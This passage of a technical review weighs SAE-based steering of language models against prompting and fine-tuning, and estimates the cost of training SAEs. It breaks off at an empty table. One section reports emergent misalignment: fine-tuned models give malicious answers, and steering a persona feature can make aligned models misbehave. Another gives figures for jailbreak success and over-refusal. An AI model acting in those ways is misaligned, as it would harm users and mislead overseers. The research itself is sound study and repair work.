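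Some of the gain also came from an easier task. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the old labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train new adapters and used its earlier score on the old concepts for comparison. Their result shows that SAE features can reach that earlier score, but not that SAEs match LoRA on the same task.

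The method also needs thousands of tagged posts to choose features, which removes part of the appeal of SAEs, since they need no labelled data. A developer who has those posts could use them to train a ReFT-r1 direction or a LoRA adapter. The results may not hold for other models either. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same approach on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs and could not steer it well.

Their examples cast some doubt on the AxBench ratings. Steered with an ornithology feature, the model wrote a biography of Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches, and the judge gave it zero for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found no clear bias in the ratings, but errors like this would lower the score of any method that produced unusual text.

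### Damage to other abilities

Even when steering produces the right behaviour, it can make the model worse at other things. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an early test of this from late 2024. Researchers at EleutherAI and Microsoft trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small model that had already had extensive safety training. They asked the model for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail and looked at the features that were active while it refused. There were fewer than 100 candidates, and they chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of other harmful requests. They then clamped it to 10 or 12 and compared the results with an ordinary system prompt telling the model to think about safety:

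| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

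The prompts in the first two rows come from Wild Guard, a collection that includes requests written to trick a model. Steering was much better than the system prompt at getting the model to refuse the harmful ones. But at the higher setting, the steered model also refused two-thirds of the harmless ones, and the number of mathematics problems it answered correctly fell by more than half. The system prompt stopped more of the attacks spread over several turns and left accuracy almost unchanged. But on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the system prompt raised refusals from 21.6% to 55.2%, while clamping to 10 raised them to 36.4%.

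The researchers found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question, so excessive caution does not explain its loss of accuracy. It gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C disproportionately often. Amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, did at least as much damage, and one output included the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised refusals of harmful prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%.

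These results come from one SAE per model, and the researchers note that a larger one might have had a more precise refusal feature. They also suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky, which would leave ordinary questions unaffected. This adds another component to build and run. Cho and colleagues later found excessive refusals in Gemma 2 2B as well.

More recent work suggests that developers can predict some of the side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, all with public SAEs. For each feature, Duan measured whether steering pushed the model's predictions in a consistent direction across texts, and how many other features it disturbed. Duan then tried to forecast both with a statistical model, using information available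 before steering, such as how closely the feature's direction resembles others in the dictionary and which features tend to be active with it.

The forecasts were useful, but their benefits differed between models. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean were more consistent and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama 3.1 8B the only benefit was that they disturbed fewer features, in Pythia-70M the only reliable benefit was greater consistency, and in Gemma 2 2B the benefit was partial. The most informative statistics also differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the forecast for each model and SAE. Duan measured how a small push at the last token of each text changed predictions and features. Whether screening would prevent the large benchmark losses seen in Phi-3 Mini remains untested.

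### Steering without an SAE

Developers who prefer steering to prompting or fine-tuning can do it without an SAE, most simply with a direction computed from differences in activations. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025) compared this method with steering by single SAE features on Gemma 2 models.

The better steering method depended on the output format. For JSON, a structured data format, the difference direction succeeded 97.6% of the time and the best SAE feature 43.9%, while adding the word "JSON" to the prompt succeeded 67.1% of the time. The two kinds of steering were close on lowercase text (95.6% and 92.2%), and both beat an explicit instruction (80.0%). On uppercase text, an SAE feature did best at 81.6%, compared with 70.1% for the instruction and 65.5% for the difference direction. That feature's public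 label refers to rules and conditions in user agreements, so searching the labels for capital letters would not have turned it up. Xie found it by checking which features became active when the instruction was present.

On mathematics problems, the SAE feature usually did better than the difference direction, but a single word of prompting did about as well. The results for Gemma 2 9B, before any instruction tuning, were:

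| Test | Unsteered | Difference direction | SAE feature | One-word prompt ("to") | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.4% | 58.7% | 52.2% | 51.6% | 69.7% |
| ASDIV | 73.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| MAWPS | 80.8% | 82.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 95.3% |
| SVAMP | 64.7% | 56.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% | 80.6% |

These figures count an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it. The similarity between the SAE feature and the one-word prompt has a likely explanation in the way Xie steered. A constant push made the model repeat words such as "Since", so Xie reduced the strength as the answer went on. At token t, counting from zero, the strength was

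s_t = s_0 / (1 + ωt)^k

With the best settings on GSM8K (s_0 = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3), the steering strength fell from 400 at the first token to 3.2 at the ninth. The steering mainly changed how the answer began, as a one-word prompt also does. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt beat every other method on all four tests and required no access to the model's activations.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, first steered with an SAE and then found a way to steer without one. For the SAE method, they asked GPT-4.1 to write two versions of the solution to each of 100 mathematics problems, one describing the reasoning in words and the other using only symbols. Features for things like commas were about equally active in both versions, so they looked for the features whose average activity differed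 most and steered with one of those.

Their reason for dropping the SAE can be put in one line of algebra. If x̄ and ȳ are the average activations for the verbal and symbolic versions, the SAE's constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving only the features and the error:

x̄ − ȳ = Σ (z̄_i^x − z̄_i^y) d_i + (ē^x − ē^y)

Here z̄_i is the average activity of feature i in each version, d_i is its decoder direction and ē is the average error. The difference between the activations therefore contains a mixture of the differences in feature activity that the SAE method is used to find. Li and colleagues searched for a direction that captured as much of these differences as possible across the problems.

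On a version of Llama 3 8B trained for reasoning by the Chinese company DeepSeek, this worked at least as well as the SAE:

| Test | Unsteered | With an SAE | Without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (300 questions) | 82.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| MATH, levels 3 and 4 | 78.1% | 79.8% | 82.8% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 73.0% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| MathOAI | 78.6% | 83.4% | 83.0% |

The gains are small, only nine questions on GSM8K, and Li and colleagues used the GSM8K questions both to search for good settings and to report results. They also drew the 100 problems from MathOAI, one of the four tests. These choices may exaggerate the benefit of steering, but they give little reason to think the SAE did something the simpler method couldn't. The simpler method, which needs no SAE, also raised accuracy by one to four points on a small Qwen model for which no SAE was available.

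### Repairing a model that fine-tuning has damaged

Fine-tuning also has side effects. One is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. This seems to be a strong argument for steering, since SAEs have helped researchers understand the problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to compare OpenAI models before and after such training. They found several features for misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the behaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it.

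But they also found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a misaligned model's normal behaviour. Such a small training job costs little, so steering would not save much.

Steering can make the same repair. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models and found that steering a single feature could return a misaligned model to nearly its original rate of bad answers. Steering in the opposite direction made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. The SAE also showed that the harmful training had strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. A developer who only wants the model to behave again can fine-tune it on harmless examples, but one who wants to know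 what went wrong has good reason to use an SAE.

### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and critics of SAE steering agree that the choice of feature matters a great deal. None of the replies to AxBench shows an SAE beating a good prompt on that benchmark. The disagreement about cost is largely about whether to include the cost of training the SAE. Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen, and Xie all used public SAEs, so they didn't have to pay for training. Li and colleagues argue that training an SAE is slow and expensive, and that nobody is likely to do it for every layer of every model.

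Supporters and critics of SAE steering also disagree about whether the poor results reflect the method or the way researchers have applied it. The unfiltered SAE score at one layer of Gemma 2 9B was 0.140 in AxBench but 0.387 when Arad and colleagues repeated the test. In Phi-3 Mini, raising a clamp from 10 to 12 halved accuracy in mathematics. Supporters can reasonably argue that better settings would help, but critics can reply that finding those settings is part of the work the method requires, and the settings used to train the SAE add further choices.

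These experiments offer the least evidence on reproducibility. The comparisons on AxBench, formatting and mathematics all reused saved SAEs, and the refusal experiments used one SAE for each model. None of them tests whether steering or fine-tuning gives the same results when re-derived.

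## What it costs to train a sparse autoencoder

Training one SAE at one layer of an open model with 8 billion weights should take about half a day on a single modern graphics processor (GPU) if the code runs efficiently, and perhaps two days if it doesn't. Li and colleagues call SAE training slow and expensive, which it becomes when a project needs an SAE for every layer, a very wide dictionary, a much larger model or dozens of trial runs.

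A developer has to run the language model over a large body of text to collect activations, store them if training will use them more than once, train the SAE on them, and label its features.

### Running the model and training the SAE

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training one takes about six. Collecting activations from a middle layer requires running only the layers up to that point, so only their weights count toward the total.

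The cost of training the SAE depends on the length of an activation, d, and the dictionary width, F. Each feature has d weights in the encoder and another d in the decoder, so the SAE has 2dF weights in all. Training it therefore takes

6 × 2dF = 12dF operations per token

This is a slight overestimate. The language model stays frozen, so training can skip tracing the error back through the encoder to the activation, which lowers the count to about 10dF.

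In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained an SAE with about 131,000 features on 1.28 billion tokens. It was trained on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The paper does not report how long training took, but the formulas give an estimate. The first half of the layers contains about 3.5 billion weights, and the SAE has exactly 131,072 features if the number is a power of two, as is usual.

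| Step | Operations per token | Operations in total | Hours on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model to the middle layer | 7.0 × 10⁹ | 8.9 × 10¹⁸ | 6.2 |
| Training the SAE | 6.4 × 10⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 |
| Both | 13.4 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 11.9 |

The last column is based on a speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum of an H100, a common data-centre GPU. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour, the run would cost about $36. It would also fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. The SAE has just over a billion weights and needs about 17 gigabytes during training, and the first half of the language model needs about 7 more.

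In this example, running the language model and training the SAE take nearly the same number of operations, but the SAE's share grows with the dictionary width. Training the SAE would account for about a tenth of the operations with 16,384 features and nearly nine-tenths with a million.

Sparse kernels, which are GPU routines that skip inactive features, can greatly reduce the computation needed to train an SAE. A TopK SAE has to compute the activity of every feature to find the k largest, which takes 2dF operations. The remaining calculations involve only those k features and take about 8dk operations. With k = 32, that is about a million operations, compared with a billion for finding the active features. Training the SAE therefore takes about a sixth as many operations as the dense formula gives, and the whole run would take a little over seven hours instead of twelve. The real saving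 is likely to be smaller, because GPUs are less efficient at scattered calculations than at large, regular ones.

Some steering methods need many SAEs, such as the 25 that Cho and colleagues used. Training an SAE of the size above for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B would take about eight days on one GPU without sparse kernels. Compared with training a single SAE, this takes 32 times as much compute for the SAEs but only twice as much for running the model, because one pass through the whole model provides activations for every layer.

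### Storing the activations

In 16-bit form, each activation in the example takes 8,192 bytes, so all 1.28 billion would take 10.5 terabytes (TB). At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, storing them for a month would cost about $210, nearly six times as much as the GPU.

A developer who wants only one SAE can avoid this by running the model and the SAE side by side and discarding each activation after use. Storing activations is worthwhile when several SAEs will train on them, since the model then has to run only once. Training six SAEs with 16,384 features each would take about 41 GPU-hours if the model ran again for each, and about 10 if all six used the same stored activations. With 131,072 features each, storage would reduce the total from about 72 GPU-hours to 41, a proportionally smaller saving. Another option is to train all six at once on one stream of activations, which needs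 no large store but more GPU memory.

### Reported training times

Real training runs can be much slower than the formula suggests. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes SAEs for Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B that control which language the model writes in, and reports that each SAE took about 3 hours to train on one H100 with about 123 million tokens. For the middle layer of Llama and a dictionary of 32,768 features, the formula predicts about 45 minutes, so training ran at about a quarter of the assumed speed. At that speed, the 12-hour example would take about two days. One likely reason for the difference is that the SAEs were trained in 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than 16-bit.

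The main text of the same paper gives a much larger figure, 2.1 billion tokens, which is probably the size of the collection the training text came from. The appendix lists 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or 123 million tokens in total. Even at its maximum speed, an H100 could not run 2.1 billion tokens as far as the middle of an 8-billion-weight model in three hours.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, which tests whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They combined five SAE designs with six values of L0 for each of three models. Every SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on about 500 million tokens. They used two A800s, an older type of GPU with about a third of the H100's maximum speed.

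| Model | Hours to train 30 SAEs | GPU-hours per SAE | Hours to test 30 SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 17 | 1.1 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37 | 2.5 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60 | 4.0 | 69 |

The last column adds up the reported minutes for six standard tests of SAE quality on the same two GPUs. Testing took longer than training for both Gemma models. Someone who only wants to steer a model could skip most of these tests, but would still need some way to tell a good SAE from a bad one.

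The GPU-hours per SAE probably understate the GPU time needed to train one SAE alone. If Wang, Hu and colleagues had run Gemma 2 9B separately for each of its 30 SAEs, both GPUs would have had to run at close to their theoretical maximum for the full 60 hours. They much more likely trained several SAEs on the same activations. Training a single SAE for that model would take about ten GPU-hours at 40% of the A800's maximum speed, compared with the four in the table.

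Research projects cost far more than single runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. Whereas an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder predicts the output of one part of a layer from that part's input. The two have almost the same structure, so their training costs are comparable. A typical run at one layer took about 3 hours on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. For the whole project, Shabalin and Piotrowski estimate 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, and about two-thirds of that went on training:

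| Work | H200-hours |
|---|---|
| Training TopK transcoders at one layer of Gemma 3 4B | about 300 |
| Training five transcoders on every layer of the model | about 140 |
| Training JumpReLU transcoders with various settings | 225–350 |
| Collecting activations for one standard test | about 75 |
| Tracing how features affect one another | about 65 |

The total excludes exploratory runs that did not produce published results, although the estimates for the other runs may be high. A developer who can copy a recipe that already works for the same model may need only one run, but having to search for good settings would probably bring the cost closer to that of a research project.

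### Labelling the features

Wang, Hu and colleagues describe features with a common automatic method. A language model reads 15 short passages in which a feature is active and writes a one-sentence description. To check the description, the language model then predicts which of 14 new passages activate the feature. Each passage is 21 tokens long, so the two requests total somewhat more than 1,000 tokens per feature, including the instructions.

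Labelling all 131,072 features in the example would therefore take about 260,000 requests and 150 million tokens. At 15 cents per million input tokens, GPT-4o-mini's launch price in 2024, this would cost less than $30. A stronger model could cost many times more. The time may matter more than the price. Wang, Hu and colleagues took 8 to 12 minutes per SAE to evaluate 1,000 features. At that rate, the full dictionary would take 17 to 26 hours, though it should take less because one pass over the text can collect examples for every feature.

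Researchers often label only a sample of an SAE's features. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained 36 SAEs for each of four language models and used GPT-4o-mini to describe at most 1,000 of the roughly 16,000 features in an SAE. That may be enough to judge an SAE's quality, but a developer searching for a particular concept needs labels for all the features or some other way to find the right one.

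Cheap labels can also be wrong or too vague. GPT-4o-mini described one feature in *DLM-Scope* as responding to the letter "e". From that description, it predicted that all 14 test passages would activate the feature, but only four did. Checking labels by steering with each feature would be more reliable but cost much more.

### The largest SAEs

Training compute rises steeply with dictionary width, because a wider dictionary usually needs more training data as well. For Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists 4 billion training tokens for a dictionary of about 16,000 features, 8 billion for those with 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion for one with a million. On Gemma 2 2B, the widest SAE has 64 times as many features as the narrowest and trains on four times as many tokens, so it takes 256 times as much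 SAE computation. By the dense formula, training on one H100 takes a little over an hour for the narrowest and 13 days for the widest, not counting the time needed to run the language model.

The full collection has more than 400 SAEs, and few developers could afford to build one like it. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that producing them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 TB) of activations. At the speed assumed above, that computation would take more than 40,000 GPU-hours. Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion weights.

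The compute needed to train SAEs for commercial models is harder to estimate, because developers keep the models' dimensions secret. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 with 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens. If GPT-4's activations had 10,000 numbers each, which is only a guess, training the SAE would take about 8 × 10²² operations by the dense formula, or about 56,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI used sparse kernels, which could have cut this to about 9,000 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the compute needed to run GPT-4.

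Templeton and colleagues did not publish the total computation for their Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs either, but they describe how they chose the sizes. They first trained many SAEs to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between features and training steps. With more computation, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They then tried several learning rates, which control how far the weights move at each step. These preliminary runs add to the computation needed to produce the final SAEs.

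Much of the computation used to train the widest SAE was wasted on dead features, which Templeton and colleagues defined as those never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left the widest with only about 12 million live features. Dense training takes as much computation for a dead feature as for a live one. Some of the dead features may respond to concepts too rare to appear in the sample. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features.

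Collecting activations from the largest models is also a difficult engineering task. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company did it for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. The model uses only about 32 billion of them on each token, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests, but it still must be split across eight GPUs. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from one layer, which took about 33 TB of storage after compression.

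Collecting the activations would have taken about a year at 100 tokens a second, the speed Goodfire gives as an example of a naive approach. Goodfire instead modified SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users at once. Because the model only read existing text, it could process many tokens in parallel. A separate process copied the activations to disk so that the model could keep running. Each group of eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens a second, and ten groups finished in about six hours, using roughly 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used it to steer the model's reasoning, but did not report the cost of that training.

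### Replaying a limited set of activations

To reduce storage, Koriagin and colleagues tested how many different activations an SAE needs, since it can train on the same one more than once. They trained 96 SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B, using four dictionary widths and three lengths of training. For each combination, they tried eight store sizes, ranging from one large enough to avoid repeats to one so small that each activation was used 128 times.

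They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in unseen activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. Very small stores gave poor results. In the shortest training runs, for example, the narrowest SAE reached 0.580 with a store of 1 million different activations and 0.639 with 128 million. But above a certain size, a larger store made almost no difference. The table gives the smallest store that came within 0.005 of the best result, with the storage saving in brackets.

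| Dictionary width | 128 million training examples | 640 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (16×) | 20 million (32×) | 20 million (64×) |
| 32,000 | 16 million (8×) | 40 million (16×) | 40 million (32×) |
| 64,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 80 million (16×) |
| 128,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 160 million (8×) |

In the longest runs, doubling the dictionary width doubled the number of distinct activations needed. Training the narrower dictionaries on 1.28 billion examples took no more distinct activations than training them on 640 million, so the extra examples could all be repeats.

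Koriagin and colleagues summarised the results in a formula. Let U be the number of different activations and N the total number of training examples, so that each activation is repeated R = N/U − 1 times after its first use. The repeats are worth less than new activations, and the whole run is worth

N_eff = U [1 + R\* (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

new activations. R\* describes how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is much smaller than R\*, a repeat is almost as good as a new activation. When R is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing, and N_eff levels off at U(1 + R\*). Wider dictionaries tolerate fewer repeats, which the formula captures by making R\* depend on the dictionary width D:

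R\* = 103.3 D^(−0.526)

The predicted explained variance is then

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 D^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477)

The first number is the estimated ceiling for this model and layer at an L0 of 32. The next term is the loss from a limited number of features, and the last is the loss from limited data. The coefficients match the measured results when D is in thousands and activations are in millions.

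For the example with 128,000 features, R\* is about 8. With a store of 160 million activations and 1.28 billion training examples, each activation is repeated seven times. According to the formula, this run is equivalent to training on about 910 million new activations and should reach an explained variance of 0.712, compared with 0.715 if every activation were new. With a store of only 10 million, the run is equivalent to training on about 90 million new activations, and the predicted explained variance falls to 0.678.

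The formula fits the 96 results closely, with a typical error of about 0.005. But a difference of that size also decides whether a store is large enough, so the formula is better for a first estimate than for an exact choice. Choosing by the formula gave the same store as choosing by the measurements in six of the twelve combinations, and one twice as large in the other six.

Replay reduces how often the language model has to run, but it saves no SAE computation because the SAE still trains on the same number of examples. The next table applies the cost formulas to the longest runs and compares replay with collecting a new activation for every training example.

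| Dictionary width | Space needed with replay | Saving in storage | Saving in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.16 TB | 64× | 8.5× |
| 32,768 | 0.33 TB | 32× | 4.7× |
| 65,536 | 0.66 TB | 16× | 2.8× |
| 131,072 | 1.3 TB | 8× | 1.8× |

With 131,072 features, replay would shorten the run only from about 12 hours to 6.5, because training the SAE still takes 5.7. Sparse kernels shorten that training, so combining the two methods would bring the whole run below two hours. These figures are estimates from operation counts, since Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times. A project that already shares one set of activations among many SAEs would save less computation, because it already runs the model once for all of them.

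The storage savings also depend on how much loss is acceptable and on the type of text. For runs with 640 million training examples, halving the loss tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the required store for three of the four dictionary widths. At a width of 32,000, the required store was 80 million activations for mathematical text, but 40 million for either Python code or ordinary web text. The general pattern held at two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen models, and for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

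Explained variance may be the wrong measure to preserve for steering, because it is an average and a rare concept contributes very little to it. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 10 million, independently of the surrounding text. A full set of 1.28 billion activations would contain about 128 examples. A store of 20 million would contain two on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. An SAE can't learn a feature from replay if the store has no examples of it, so a developer who needs an unusual concept should use a larger store or add text about it.

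Koriagin and colleagues also checked other measures of quality. Automatic descriptions of the features remained accurate with the smaller stores, and the features were about equally good at detecting a range of concepts. Feature absorption, a fault in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover, got worse as the store grew for two of the three widths tested. The researchers did not test steering. They also trained only one SAE for each setting, so the results don't show whether replay makes features less reproducible.

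### One SAE for several values of L0

Training fewer SAEs also lowers the cost. Wang, Hu and colleagues used six values of L0 for each SAE design, and *DLM-Scope* used six at each layer, because an SAE trained for one value usually works less well at another. If someone trains a TopK SAE with k = 128 and later keeps only the 32 most active features, the reconstruction is worse than that of an SAE trained with k = 32.

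Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, changed the training objective so that a single SAE works for every k up to a chosen maximum K. Let x̂_j be the reconstruction from only the j most active features. Standard TopK training minimises the error of the last reconstruction, x̂_K. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, minimises the average error of all of them:

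loss = (1/K) (‖x − x̂_1‖² + ‖x − x̂_2‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_K‖²)

In the example from the explanation of steering, the activation was (3, 1, 2), and the two active features contributed (2.5, 0, 0) and (0, 1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.45 with both features and 5.25 with only the more active one. Standard training with k = 2 would minimize only the first error. HierarchicalTopK would minimize the average of the two, 2.85, so it would also train the SAE to reduce the error from using its most active feature alone.

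A running total gives all 128 reconstructions in a single pass, because each one is the previous reconstruction plus one more feature. In a speed test with 65,536 features, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds with HierarchicalTopK, 9.92 with standard TopK in similarly optimised code, and 10.48 with OpenAI's original TopK code.

On Gemma 2 2B, a single HierarchicalTopK SAE, trained for every k up to 128, reconstructed activations at least as well as separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with k = 32, 64 and 128. One training run could therefore replace three, saving two-thirds of the SAE computation. With the other methods, features became harder to describe as k increased, but with HierarchicalTopK they were almost as easy to describe at k = 128 as at k = 32. Above k = 128, beyond its training range, HierarchicalTopK lost its advantage, while a BatchTopK SAE continued to improve up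 to about k = 512.

Unlike replay, this method does not reduce the number of activations a training run needs. The savings apply only to L0, so a developer must still train separate SAEs for different layers or dictionary widths. Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on one language model and did not try steering. Their project took about 20 GPU-days on H100s, including preliminary experiments, although a single run should take under three hours according to the formula.

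## How sensitive the result is to training settings

The half-day estimate for training one SAE applies only if the developer already knows which layer, dictionary width, L0, design (such as TopK or JumpReLU) and learning rate to use. A poor choice can produce an SAE that reconstructs activations well but has features that steer badly, so developers usually need to train several SAEs and compare them. Which one scores best often depends on which of the usual metrics they use.

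A low reconstruction error, the obvious score to use because training minimises it, doesn't prove that the SAE has identified the concepts in an activation correctly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three concepts stored in two numbers. The first concept has its own number, while the second raises the other number and the third lowers it. If the concepts have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8), or (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with one feature for each concept gives them strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it scores the strongest concept below the first and fails to detect the third.

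The directions in this example are correct, so adding one of them to the activation would still work. But a method that chooses features by how active they are could choose the wrong one. Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when concepts are so rare that two almost never occur together.

### Mixing, absorption and splitting

An L0 that is too low can make the directions themselves wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show why with two concepts at right angles, which we can call "animal", with the direction (1, 0), and "dog", with the direction (0, 1). Suppose that 40% of tokens involve some other animal and have the activation (1, 0). Another 40% involve a dog, which is also an animal, and have the activation (1, 1). The remaining 20% involve neither. The average token has 1.2 active concepts, but the SAE may use only one feature at a time. The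 table gives the squared error for three possible dictionaries:

| Animal feature | Dog feature | Error on other animals | Error on dogs | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.83, 0.55) | (0, 1) | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary, in the first row, has the highest error. In the second row, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, the animal feature includes part of the dog direction. This mixing more than halves the error, so training moves towards it. Steering with this animal feature at a strength of 10 pushes the model 8.3 units towards animals and 5.5 towards dogs.

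In the third row, absorption removes the error entirely. The dog feature covers both concepts, and the animal feature stays inactive on dogs. If a developer clamped the animal feature to zero to stop the model from mentioning animals, nothing would change on tokens about dogs, where the feature is already at zero. Absorption can happen even when L0 isn't too low, because SAE training rewards using fewer active features, and absorption lets one feature represent both concepts. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that absorption increased with L0 in Qwen2.5-3B, although this reasoning suggests that a higher L0 should reduce it.

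A wider SAE can split a general feature into several narrow ones. Suppose "rain" has the activation (1, 0.5) and "snow" has (1, −0.5). An SAE with room for only one feature would do best with the direction (1, 0), a general weather feature, and would leave a squared error of 0.25 on each word. With two features, it can give each word its own direction and remove the error. Splitting helps someone who wants to steer the model toward snow, but steering it toward weather in general then requires finding both features and adding them in equal amounts, which is harder if the concept has split into dozens of features.

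A dictionary that is too narrow also causes problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 features on simulated activations built from 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. The best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, and the features were still partly mixed at that setting. Width and L0 therefore have to be chosen together.

### Finding the right L0

When the SAE had all 50 features, training with an L0 of 11 recovered every concept. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, but at 5, every feature was affected. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary limited to the same L0 (4.88), so a developer who compared the two by reconstruction would discard the correct one.

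If two concepts rarely occur together, a low L0 also mixes a small negative amount of each into the other's feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry feature that might contain a small negative amount of Harry Potter. Steering with that feature would push the model in a direction that may not correspond to anything in its training.

Their simulations suggest that starting with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. The SAE still learned the correct features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, but many features stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11.

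Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so researchers looked for indirect signs of it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features at a range of L0 values and measured how well a few features could detect labelled concepts in more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200. They also measured how similar the decoder directions were, since features that have the same concept mixed into them should point in more similar directions. In the simulation, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. In the real models, it rose sharply when L0 was very low, but in one of them it barely changed over a wide range of higher values. Measuring similarity needs no labelled data, but it is better for ruling out a bad L0 than for choosing the best one.

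Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked had an L0 below 100. They suspect this helps explain the poor steering results in AxBench, but they did not test steering.

The best L0 also depends on the SAE's design. At an L0 of 750, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B seemed to have some features that were active too often and others that were active too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature, lost much less accuracy at high L0.

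### What a higher k does to rare features

A higher L0 has a drawback of its own. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They call the probability of this the feature's sensitivity. They trained TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using every combination of three widths and three values of k, with three seeds for each, or 27 SAEs in all. The table shows the average sensitivity of rare features, meaning those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time:

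| Setting | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
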